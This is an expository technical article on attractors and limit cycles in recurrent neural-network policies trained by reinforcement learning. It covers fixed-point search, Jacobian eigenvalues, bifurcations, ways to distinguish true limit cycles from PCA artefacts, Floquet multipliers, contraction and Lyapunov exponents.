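# Attractors and limit cycles in recurrent policies trained by reinforcement learning

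## Recurrent policies, hidden states and attractors

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses actions and carries a memory from one time step to the next. This memory, called the hidden state, is a vector of numbers that the network updates with each new observation. Researchers train such networks to balance poles, walk, navigate mazes and play video games. As a trained policy runs, its hidden state traces a path through the space of possible values. The hidden state may settle at a fixed point, circulate on a closed loop, or do neither. Researchers study which of these happens and where the loops come from, mostly using tools from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

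### The policy and its memory

Two equations describe a recurrent policy:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = g(h(t+1))

Here o(t) is the observation at step t, h(t) is the hidden state and a(t) is the action. The function f contains the trained weights and updates the hidden state. The readout g, often a single linear layer, turns the hidden state into an action or into probabilities over actions. Conventions vary a little. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, let the action depend on o(t) and h(t), which covers the form above because h(t+1) is a function of those two. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, work in continuous time and replace the step-by-step update with a differential equation for h.

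Memory is useful when a single observation does not determine the state. A photograph of a pole hinged to a cart shows the pole's angle but not the direction in which it is falling. Two junctions in a maze can look identical to the agent but require different turns, a problem that *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) calls state aliasing. If the observation reveals the whole state, the agent does not need memory, because some optimal policy is memoryless, as *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) points out. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the observation hides part of the state, the best action can depend on the entire history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The usual remedy, described in *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021), is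 to use a recurrent network that summarises the history in a hidden state of fixed size.

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares drug-dosing policies with and without recurrence on simulated patients, using ten training runs per method. The two kinds of policy performed similarly when given the full state, but the recurrent policies did much better when given incomplete, noisy readings.

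It is less clear what the hidden state represents. The standard view is that it approximates a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment. Leeftink and colleagues argue that it only needs to encode the part of the belief that determines the best action, which is the gradient of the value function (how quickly the expected future cost changes as the state changes). They also found that, on a stabilisation task where they could compute this gradient numerically, most policies trained on reward alone encoded no more of it than a linear readout could extract from the environment state. Researchers can still study how the hidden state changes over time without first settling what it represents.

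### Four ways to train a network

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from numerical rewards rather than from being given the right actions. The network acts, the environment returns a reward, and training changes the weights to raise the expected total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The network's actions therefore determine the data it learns from.

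*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that alternates between running the current policy to gather experience and making several passes of gradient ascent over that experience. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of the action's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. The objective gives no gain for pushing this ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, which discourages large policy changes in a single update.

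Evolution strategies need no gradient through the network. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), each round adds random noise to many copies of the weights, runs every copy for an episode, and shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored well. The method uses only the total reward from each episode.

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with its correct output, and training reduces the difference between that output and the network's. Recurrent networks are commonly trained by propagating the gradient of the error backwards through the time steps. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) analyses this procedure. The input sequences usually exist before training begins, so the network's outputs cannot change its later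 inputs.

### Where a state can go

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, defines a dynamical system as a set of times, a state space, and a rule that carries the state at one time to the state at another. The state space is the set of all possible states. The state of a playground swing consists of two numbers, its angle and angular speed, so its state space is a plane. A trajectory is the path the state follows through this space. If nobody pushes the swing, its trajectory spirals towards the centre. A hidden state with 128 numbers has a 128-dimensional state space. Researchers usually plot trajectories in such a space using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects high-dimensional data onto the few directions in which it varies most.

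An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the attractor at the bottom. Agliari, Bischi and Gardini, in *Some Methods for the Global Analysis of Closed Invariant Curves*, also require that some trajectory inside the set pass arbitrarily close to every point of it, which prevents two separate attractors from counting as one. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to a given attractor. Nearby starting states can lie in different basins, just as rain falling a few metres apart on either side of a watershed reaches different rivers.

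The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. A fixed point is a state h that the update maps to itself, so that h = f(h, o) while the observation o stays constant. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A swing hanging at rest is at a stable fixed point, but a pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable one. The two kinds can be distinguished by the derivatives of the update at the fixed point.

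A periodic orbit is a trajectory that returns to its starting state after a fixed time and then repeats. A frictionless pendulum has one for every size of swing, so a nudge moves it from one periodic orbit to another. A limit cycle is a periodic orbit that is isolated, meaning that no other periodic orbits lie right next to it. The pendulum of a grandfather clock, for example, loses energy to friction and regains it from a falling weight. The gain matches the loss at only one size of swing, and the pendulum returns to that swing after a nudge. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) defines a limit cycle as a closed, non-constant and isolated orbit. A limit cycle can also be unstable and repel nearby trajectories, but the term on its own usually means a stable one.

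Motion on a quasi-periodic attractor combines oscillations whose frequencies have irrational ratios, so it never exactly repeats. For example, if the indicators on two cars blink at such rates, they drift in and out of step, and their combined pattern repeatedly comes close to earlier patterns without ever matching one.

Chaos is the remaining case. In weather, for example, two almost identical starting conditions give different forecasts within a couple of weeks, although both remain within the range of possible weather. Mikhaeil and colleagues define a chaotic orbit as one that never settles into a periodic orbit and from which small differences grow exponentially on average in at least one direction. They proved that training gradients diverge in chaotic recurrent networks but stay bounded in networks that converge to a stable fixed point or cycle. This could bias any network trained by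 gradients towards non-chaotic dynamics, whatever its task. Evolution strategies don't use backpropagation, so they lack this particular bias and are a useful comparison.

### Two kinds of loop in a network that moves in steps

The clock moves continuously, but most recurrent policies update their state in discrete steps. A limit cycle in continuous time has two different counterparts in discrete time.

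A network with a single unit and no input can cycle. One example is h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting at 0.1, the state goes to −0.20, 0.38, −0.64, 0.85 and −0.94, and soon approaches an exact two-step cycle between about 0.96 and −0.96. In general, a k-step cycle consists of k states, each of which returns to itself after k updates and no sooner. *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (2019) gives a longer example, a stable six-step cycle in a class of maps with applications to recurrent networks.

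With two units, the state can also settle onto a circle. A standard example in *Bifurcations of Maps* (2019), a set of lecture slides, turns the state through a fixed angle at every step and rescales its distance r from the origin. Let the rescaling factor be 1.25 − 0.25r². Inside the circle r = 1 the state moves outwards, a little outside it the state moves inwards, and close to the circle each step halves the remaining gap, so nearby trajectories wind onto the circle. Once on the circle, a state that turns 72 degrees per step returns to its starting point after five steps. If it turns one radian per step, about 57.3 degrees, it never returns, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of full turns. *Quasi-periodic dynamics and the circle maps* states the general rule for uniform rotation. If the step is a fraction p/q of a full turn, the orbit closes after q steps and p revolutions.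 If the fraction is irrational, as with one radian, the orbit is quasi-periodic and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle.

Agliari and colleagues describe a closed curve in discrete time as the closure of infinitely many distinct trajectories, either periodic or quasi-periodic, whereas the clock's closed curve is a single trajectory. Papers on recurrent networks tend to say "limit cycle" in both cases. Li and colleagues, for instance, model agent and environment as a system that moves in steps, yet they describe an attracting limit cycle as equivalent to a circle. That description fits a limit cycle in continuous time and a closed curve that the state moves around in steps, but an exact k-step cycle is only k separate points.

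In the two-step cycle above, every small disturbance dies out, including one that pushes the state forwards or backwards along its route. On a curve with quasi-periodic motion, a push off the curve dies out, but a push along it permanently shifts the timing. It may be impossible to tell the two cases apart from a plot, because a few hundred points from a cycle with a very long period look just like those from an orbit that never closes. A computer also stores numbers to finite precision, so even the "irrational" orbit of a simulated network must eventually repeat, but this matters only if it repeats on the timescale of the task.

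### Three systems and three kinds of cycle

If a plot of a trained agent's hidden state shows a loop, the network may be producing the loop alone or following a rhythm in its input, or the loop may exist only while the agent and its environment act on each other. Each possibility corresponds to a different dynamical system to analyse. The cases that follow, from balancing poles to playing Atari games, are classified by which possibility applies.

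If the network is cut off from its environment and the observation is held at a constant value c, the hidden state follows h(t+1) = f(h(t), c). A cycle that persists under these conditions is an internal cycle. The single unit that flips between 0.96 and −0.96 has one. Whether a cycle persists can depend on c. For example, adding a constant input of 3 inside that unit's tanh makes it settle at a fixed value. A claim that a network "oscillates on its own" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input.

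One can instead feed the network a repeating sequence of made-up or previously recorded observations that does not depend on the network's outputs. The network's periodic response is a driven cycle. For example, if the unit is changed to h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t) + o(t)), it settles to a fixed point under any constant input, so it has no internal cycle. When the input alternates between 1 and −1, the unit alternates between about 0.60 and −0.60 for as long as the input lasts.

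Alternatively, one can leave the loop between network and environment intact and study the joint system, whose state is the pair (s, h) of environment state and hidden state. A periodic orbit of this system is a closed-loop cycle, in which the actions produce the observations that sustain it. *The dynamics of perception and action* treats several tasks this way, including bouncing a ball on a racquet, where the arm and the ball respond to each other and the bouncing depends on both. The one-unit network with a weight of 0.5 can also form such a cycle if its action is the hidden state itself and the environment returns minus twice the last action as the next observation. The network alone would settle, and the environment does not oscillate on its own, but together they make h alternate between about 0.86 and −0.86.

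Treating the agent and environment as one system predates deep learning. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled them as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. His 2003 study applied this approach to a simulated agent evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its controller had seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. The best agent scanned back and forth across each object before catching or dodging it, and averaged 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random trials. Beer analysed the coupled system, then the interaction between agent and environment, then the neurons, because he held that the behaviour could not properly be credited to any single component. Li and colleagues use the same joint state and add resets, in which the environment jumps back to the start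 when the agent reaches its goal, while the hidden state carries on.

The kinds of cycle can overlap. The human body clock has an internal cycle, since it keeps running in constant darkness, but it also synchronizes with daylight. A recording of the hidden state is not always enough to tell the kinds apart. If the observations from the closed-loop example above are recorded and replayed to the same network, h alternates exactly as before, but the cycle is now driven. Only an intervention can show the difference. If the sign of h is reversed during the replay, the unit soon returns to its old timing because the recorded observations determine it. In the closed loop, the same reversal permanently shifts the alternation by one step, since no outside signal sets the timing. Replay also leaves open whether the network's actions would have produced the observations. Li and colleagues therefore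 keep only those replayed cycles whose actions match the ones that produced the recording.

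## Finding fixed points and what surrounds them

Most studies of trained recurrent networks begin with the fixed points. Near a fixed point of the constant-input rule h(t+1) = f(h(t), c), the motion is approximately linear and so much easier to analyse. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced the standard way to find fixed points in networks with hundreds of units. Its networks ran in continuous time, but the method works equally well for networks that update in steps.

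### Searching for fixed points

Simulation alone finds only some fixed points. Under a constant input, the state often settles at a stable fixed point, and running the dynamics backwards can lead to one that repels nearby states in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others. Saddles often lie on the boundary between two basins of attraction.

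Sussillo and Barak therefore used minimisation instead of simulation. In discrete time, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½‖f(h, c) − h‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so ‖f(h, c) − h‖ is the distance the state moves in one step. q is therefore zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimiser starts from some hidden state and adjusts it to lower q, without changing the network's weights. Because the optimiser does not follow the network's dynamics, it can reach a saddle as easily as a stable fixed point. For example, starting from 0.1, the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) from the previous section settles into its two-step cycle, but minimising q from 0.1 leads to the unstable fixed point at zero.

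Each run of the optimiser finds at most one point, so the search needs many starting states. Sussillo and Barak used states that the network passed through while doing its task. They trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To check that the network used the saddles, they varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew stronger, the state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory.

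Sometimes the optimiser gets stuck at a local minimum where q is small but positive, which Sussillo and Barak call a ghost. A ghost can remain after a change in the network destroys a pair of fixed points, and trajectories still slow down near it. More generally, a slow point is any state where q is below a chosen threshold.

Slow points can serve the same purpose as fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which required it to remember two numbers. They found only two fixed points, but the network stored both numbers as the state's position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. They simulated 1,000 seconds to show where the state drifted along this sheet, but the drift was negligible over a normal trial of about 30 seconds.

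The threshold for accepting a point varies a lot between studies. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) required q below 10⁻⁸, whereas *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) used a cutoff of 0.007. These values are not directly comparable, because q depends on the scale of the hidden state and some papers divide it by the number of units. Converting q to a speed makes it easier to interpret. With the formula above, q = 10⁻⁸ means that the state moves about 0.00014 per step, or 0.014 over 100 steps if it keeps going in the same direction. Whether that is slow enough to treat the point as fixed depends on how long the task lasts.

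Several starting states usually lead to the same fixed point, so the next step is to merge points that lie very close together. *Dynamical system analysis for RNN*, a tutorial for the brain-modelling library BrainPy, starts the search from 2,200 states of a 64-unit network trained on a simple decision task. After 10,000 rounds of optimisation, 157 candidates were slow enough to keep. Merging duplicates left 69, and removing outliers left 66, which lay roughly along a line. The average value of the minimised quantity was still falling when the optimiser stopped, so some of the 2,043 rejected candidates might have reached a fixed point with more time.

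Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, free software for the whole procedure, in 2018. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, the user supplies the network, the starting states and the constant inputs. The software returns the fixed points and the Jacobian at each one.

### Reading the Jacobian

The Jacobian describes what happens to states close to a fixed point. Let δ(t) be a small displacement from the fixed point at step t. Then

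δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update at that point. The entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small change in unit j on unit i one step later. Replacing the network by this linear rule is known as linearisation.

Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by its eigenvalue λ. Some eigenvalues are complex and come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the displacement rotates as it grows or shrinks.

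| Eigenvalue | Magnitude below 1 | Magnitude above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive real number | Displacement shrinks on the same side | Displacement grows on the same side |
| Negative real number | Displacement shrinks and switches sides at every step | Displacement grows and switches sides at every step |
| Complex pair | State spirals inwards | State spirals outwards |

A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, and unstable if any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, linearisation doesn't determine stability. The one-unit network above has a single eigenvalue, −2, at its fixed point, so a small displacement from zero doubles and changes sign at each step, and the network starts to alternate.

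The magnitude also determines how long a disturbance lasts. After t steps, a displacement along an eigenvector has changed by a factor of |λ|ᵗ. Setting this factor equal to e^(−t/τ) for a stable direction gives the time constant

τ = |1/ln|λ||

This is the number of steps in which the displacement shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size or, in an unstable direction, grows by a factor of about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, and 0.99 gives about 99.5, so small differences near 1 have a large effect on memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the formula to a network that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative. The slowest direction kept information for about 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from beginning to end. *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent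 Neural Controllers* (Huang, Singh and Rajan, 2024) applied the same formula to pendulum-balancing policies trained by reinforcement learning. Other researchers have used fixed points to classify the attractors of decision networks.

For a complex pair of eigenvalues, the angle θ gives the rotation per step in radians, so a full turn takes 2π/θ steps. An angle of 0.2 gives a period of about 31 steps. If the magnitude is 0.9, only about 4 per cent of the displacement remains after one turn, and the oscillation is hard to see. With a magnitude of 0.99, about 73 per cent remains, and the network oscillates for several turns before it settles.

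### From a fixed point to a cycle

If a complex pair of eigenvalues has a magnitude slightly above 1, states near the fixed point spiral outwards. In many networks, the units have a limited range, so this growth has to stop. If states further out spiral inwards, both sets of trajectories approach a closed curve between them. A cycle may therefore surround an unstable fixed point with one such pair, and the angle of the pair gives an estimate of the cycle's period.

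The rotating map from the previous section, with its rescaling factor of 1.25 − 0.25r², shows how such a curve appears. If we replace 1.25 with an adjustable parameter m, the complex pair at the origin has magnitude m. At m = 0.95, states near the origin spiral into it. At m = 1.01 they spiral outwards to a circle of radius 0.2, and at m = 1.25 the circle has radius 1. The change happens at m = 1, when the pair crosses the unit circle, the set of complex numbers with magnitude 1.

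A bifurcation is a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows as a parameter varies. In a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues at a fixed point crosses the unit circle and, under certain technical conditions, a closed curve forms around the fixed point. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* describes it as the discrete-time analogue of the Hopf bifurcation, which produces a limit cycle in continuous time. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) gives a standard form for recurrent networks, in which one parameter changes the magnitude of the eigenvalues and another sets their angle.

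A complex pair of eigenvalues outside the unit circle does not prove that a stable cycle exists, because the curve may be unstable. In some systems, an unstable curve surrounds the fixed point while the point is still stable, then shrinks onto it at the bifurcation. Afterwards, nearby states move to another attractor, which may be far away.

Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator shows what the centre of a cycle looks like in a trained network. They used supervised learning to train a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave, with a constant input specifying its frequency. The 51 input levels covered frequencies from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time (periods from about 63 to 10.5 units). After training, the network kept oscillating with only the constant input, so it was generating the cycles itself.

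At each of the 51 input levels, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with 198 stable directions and two unstable ones that formed a complex pair. The criterion for stability is different here because the network ran in continuous time. As *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) explains, a fixed point is stable in continuous time if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The imaginary part of the complex pair gives the speed of rotation. At all 51 levels, this speed closely matched the frequency that the network had learned to produce, even though the oscillation took place far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak checked why the linear prediction worked so far out and found that the linear term in the network's equations was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on every trajectory.

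Later work suggests that this match between the linear frequency and the network's actual oscillation is common but not exact. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports a slightly unstable oscillation around each fixed point in several architectures trained on a sine-wave task, with small frequency errors that depended on the architecture. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examines a network that switches between a slower and a faster rhythm. The fixed point for the slower rhythm had an unstable pair of eigenvalues with magnitude 1.008 and a frequency of 27.7 Hz, and the pair for the faster rhythm had magnitude 1.011 and a frequency of 34.4 Hz. When the network ran freely from its average state in each mode, it oscillated in the corresponding frequency band. The linear frequency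 applies to very small oscillations, so some error is expected if the frequency changes as the oscillation grows.

The sine-wave generator shows only the result of training, but *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) follows the fixed points through training. At first, each input symbol had a single stable fixed point. As training continued, the state began to oscillate on its way to the fixed point, and these oscillations took longer and longer to die out. When the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue passed 1, the oscillations became permanent under constant input. This sequence is expected from a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, but the magnitude alone does not identify one, because a real eigenvalue that passes −1 also starts an oscillation, alternating between two states. The one-unit network does this when its recurrent weight passes −1.

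### Limits of the method

Linearisation is accurate only near the point around which one expands, and even small errors can build up. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their network with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point and found an error of about 10 per cent after one step. Over many steps the two trajectories diverged, and the linearised network was much worse at classifying reviews. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) also note that it is hard to choose which fixed point to expand around. There may be no suitable choice for a cycle. In a continuous-time system with two variables, every closed orbit surrounds a fixed point, but a network with hundreds of units can have a cycle with no fixed point near its centre.

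The results also depend on the chosen input. For example, the constant input of 3 that stops the one-unit network's cycle moves its fixed point to about 0.86 and changes the eigenvalue from −2 to about −0.53. Researchers who study language networks often set the input to zero, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results with the average word as input, which was itself close to zero. For a policy that plays a video game, an input of zero might be a black screen that never appears in play. Recorded observations are a safer choice, and several are worth trying.

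A running policy's actions affect its observations, so even a realistic observation does not stay constant. A fixed point found under constant input is most informative when the observation changes slowly compared with the network's time constants, as when an agent is holding a balanced pole still.

Feedback through the environment can also change whether a fixed point is stable. In the closed-loop example from the previous section, the network alone has a stable fixed point at zero, with an eigenvalue of 0.5. Including the environment's response changes the update to h(t+1) = tanh(−1.5h(t)), and the same point becomes unstable, with an eigenvalue of −1.5. Someone who analysed only the network would miss this instability. To find it, one has to differentiate the update of the joint system, which requires a model of how the environment responds to actions.

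A search for fixed points cannot find a cycle by itself. The state moves at every step of a cycle, so q is positive everywhere on it, and an optimiser that starts on the cycle will leave it. Each state on an exact k-step cycle is a fixed point of the update applied k times, so one can search for the cycle if k is known, but quasi-periodic motion has no such k. If a search finds only unstable fixed points and the hidden state stays within bounds, the state could be approaching a limit cycle, a quasi-periodic attractor or a chaotic one. It could also be approaching a stable fixed point that the search missed, since no number of starting states guarantees that a search will find every fixed point.

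## How to establish that a loop is a limit cycle

A search for fixed points cannot find a cycle, so researchers usually notice one in a plot. They record the hidden state while the policy runs, project it onto its first two or three principal components, and see a loop. Such a loop is weak evidence for a limit cycle, because several other processes also produce loops.

### Loops without a cycle

PCA can make a random walk look like a smooth curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that if a long walk of independent random steps has many more dimensions than steps, its projection onto the kth principal component is a cosine with k half-periods between start and end. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The first two components hold about 80 per cent of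 the variance, so a plot of them looks like a good summary of the data. Plotting the first component against the second gives an open arc, and plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop, even though the walk never returns to an earlier state. The proof does not cover a few hundred units recorded for a few hundred steps, so for most policies the result is a reason to be cautious about loops in PCA plots, but it does not predict what the plots will look like.

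Small differences in timing have a similar effect. Suppose that every unit is active once, with the same bump-shaped time course z(t), but that unit i runs ahead by a small time τᵢ. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* approximates the activity of such a unit as

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where aᵢ is the unit's strength and z′ is the slope of the bump. Most of the variation therefore lies along two directions, one for the bump and one for its slope. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so a plot of one against the other leaves zero, goes round and comes back after a single event. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* shows a horseshoe in simulated neurons of this kind. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss the same problem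 and add that jPCA, a related method that looks for rotations, can find them where none exist.

Some loops are real features of the hidden state but not limit cycles. For example, a policy that balances a pendulum may have a different hidden state for each angle. These states form a ring because angles form a circle, but the hidden state can stay still when the pendulum does. A network's hidden state may also loop only because it is following a periodic input.

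### Closure error and recovery

The first test uses all the units instead of two or three components. If T is the suspected period, the closure error is

E(t) = ‖h(t + T) − h(t)‖

E is zero on an exact T-periodic orbit. A horseshoe fails this test because its two ends are far apart in the full space, and a random walk fails because it doesn't repeat. A fixed point passes for every T, so one also has to check that the state moves in between. E should be small compared with both the size of the loop and the distance the state covers in one step. Otherwise the state may only be passing close to where it was before, as it does in quasi-periodic motion.

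The closure error can also show how a state approaches its cycle. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses this distance to study networks that have to remember the frequency of an earlier signal. The memory lasted only until the state reached the limit cycle. The time to converge grew during training as the networks became more accurate. In such a network, a recording of normal length would show a loop that does not quite close, even though a limit cycle exists.

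A state can have a small closure error and still be far from the orbit. If its distance from the orbit shrinks by a factor m in each period, the closure error is only 1 − m times that distance. With m = 0.999, an error of 10⁻⁵ means the state is still 0.01 from the orbit. Li and colleagues report closure errors of about 10⁻⁵ for the cycles of their maze and video-game agents, but they discarded candidates whose error exceeded a threshold, so part of this precision comes from the selection.

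The orbits of a frictionless pendulum close exactly, but none is a limit cycle because none attracts nearby trajectories. One can test for attraction by adding a small random vector to the hidden state and letting the system continue to run. If the loop is a stable limit cycle, the distance from the state to the nearest point on the original orbit shrinks to zero. The distance to where the unperturbed state would be at the same moment is the wrong measure, because the perturbed state can return to the orbit ahead of or behind that point.

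Whether a perturbed network returns to its old timing can also help show whether an outside rhythm is driving it. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks move around a limit cycle while they receive brief pulses that stand for integers. Each pulse shifts the network's position along the cycle by a nearly constant amount, regardless of when it arrives. The shifts add up over the trial to encode the answer, which only works because no outside rhythm pulls the network back into step.

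Recovery from one disturbance is weak evidence of recovery from others. A small push tests stability only near the orbit, and a larger one may move the state into another basin of attraction.

### One snapshot per period

Stability is easier to calculate if one looks at the state only once per cycle. Suppose the input repeats every T steps, and write f₀, f₁ and so on for the update under each successive input. The stroboscopic map takes the state at the start of one input period to the state at the start of the next:

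S(h) = f_(T−1)(… f₁(f₀(h)) …)

The name refers to a strobe light, which makes a spinning wheel seem to stand still if it flashes once per turn. If the hidden state repeats every input period, its snapshots all fall on one point, a fixed point of S. If it repeats every two input periods, the snapshots alternate between two points. If it is quasi-periodic, they fill out a closed curve.

The tools for fixed points now apply to S. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians at the T steps:

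J_S = J_(T−1) … J₁J₀

The eigenvalues of this product are the Floquet multipliers. Each is the factor by which a small disturbance changes over one period, and the orbit is stable if all their magnitudes are below 1. Starting from a different point on the orbit changes the matrix but not its eigenvalues.

It isn't enough to check the Jacobian at each step separately. Take a network with two units and an input of period two, and let the Jacobians at the two steps be

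J₀ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and J₁ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

with a semicolon between rows. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0.5, which would mean stability at a fixed point. Their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the orbit is unstable. Each step stretches some directions before it shrinks them, and the other step takes over while the stretching is under way.

If no input sets the period, one can use a Poincaré map instead. This map takes the state where the orbit crosses a chosen surface to the state at the next crossing in the same direction. In continuous time, a disturbance along an internal cycle neither grows nor shrinks, so one multiplier of the full period is exactly 1. The map leaves out this direction, and the remaining multipliers determine stability. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the method is approximate, because the state usually jumps over the surface and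 one has to interpolate the crossing.

*Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles in a working memory* (Pals, Macke and Barak, 2024) applied these maps to a trained network. Pals and colleagues used supervised learning to train networks of 512 units, which received a reference oscillation and one of two brief stimuli. After one stimulus, the network had to produce an oscillation roughly in phase with the reference, and after the other, an oscillation shifted from that by half a cycle. The reference came from electrical recordings in rat brains during training, but they replaced it with a sine wave for the analysis. They also restricted the recurrent weights so that three numbers describe the state, two for the network and one for the phase of the reference.

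Pals and colleagues took one snapshot per reference cycle. From many starting states, the snapshots quickly converged to one of two fixed points of the map, each corresponding to one remembered stimulus. The multipliers confirmed that both cycles were stable. They then applied one stimulus continuously and increased its strength. Beyond a critical strength, only the cycle for that stimulus remained stable. When they removed the stimulus, both cycles were stable again, but the network was already on the correct one. They also varied the reference and found regions in which the network completed two or four cycles for every reference cycle.

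### What contraction guarantees

Two stable cycles under the same input are impossible in a contracting network. Such a network has exactly one periodic response, whatever state it starts from. Stated precisely, contraction requires a number γ below 1 such that, for any two states h and k and every input o in the sequence,

‖f(h, o) − f(k, o)‖ ≤ γ‖h − k‖

If this holds and the input has period T, the stroboscopic map has exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory converges to the T-periodic orbit through it.

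To prove this, apply the inequality once for each step of the period:

‖S(h) − S(k)‖ ≤ γᵀ‖h − k‖

S therefore reduces the distance between any two states to at most γᵀ times its original value. If S had two fixed points a distance d apart, applying S would leave d unchanged, so d ≤ γᵀd. Because γᵀ < 1, d must be 0, so S has at most one fixed point.

To show that S has a fixed point, we start at any state h₀ and apply S repeatedly to get h₁, h₂ and so on. Let D be the distance from h₀ to h₁. The next distance is at most γᵀD, the one after that at most γ²ᵀD, and so on. These distances add up to at most D/(1 − γᵀ), so the sequence converges to some state h*. Since S is continuous, the sequence S(h₀), S(h₁), … converges to S(h*). But this is the original sequence shifted by one place, so it also converges to h*, and therefore S(h*) = h*.

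For any other starting state h(0), n periods of the inequality give

‖h(nT) − h*‖ ≤ γⁿᵀ‖h(0) − h*‖

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the distance also shrinks at every step within a period, so the whole trajectory converges to the orbit through h*.

Li and colleagues prove a version for networks that contract only within a region of states that trajectories never leave. The region must also include its boundary. For example, the rule h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) contracts on the interval between 0 and 1, and trajectories that start there stay there, but its only fixed point is 0, which is not in the interval if the endpoints are excluded.

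The theorem also covers constant input, which has period 1. The single periodic orbit is then a fixed point, so a contracting network cannot have an internal cycle under constant input. Under periodic input, the network always converges to a periodic orbit, whether or not that orbit is useful to the policy.

The simplest example is a single unit that halves its state and adds the input:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t), with u alternating between 1 and 0

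Here γ = 0.5 and T = 2. If h is the state just before an input of 1, the next two states are 0.5h + 1 and 0.25h + 0.5, so S(h) = 0.25h + 0.5. Solving S(h) = h gives h = 2/3, and the state after the input of 1 is 4/3. The orbit alternates between these two values, and its only Floquet multiplier is 0.25. Starting from 0, the snapshots are 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on, and starting from 10, they are 3, 1.25, 0.81 and so on.

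This orbit has no closure error, attracts every trajectory and has a multiplier well below 1. But when the input is switched off, the unit's state halves at each step and decays to 0. The cycle is stable, but the unit oscillates only when the input drives it.

### Lyapunov exponents from paired runs

Multipliers require a known period, or at least repeated crossings of a surface. A Lyapunov exponent does not, and one can estimate it by running the same system twice. The second run starts a tiny distance d(0) from the first and receives the same input. If d(k) is the distance between the runs after k steps, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over K steps is

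λ(K) = (1/K) Σ ln[d(k+1)/d(k)] = (1/K) ln[d(K)/d(0)]

with the sum running from k = 0 to K − 1. A negative value means that the runs converged on average, and a positive one that they separated. Li and colleagues use the same sum but divide by K − 1, which makes a difference of 0.1 per cent over their 1,000 steps.

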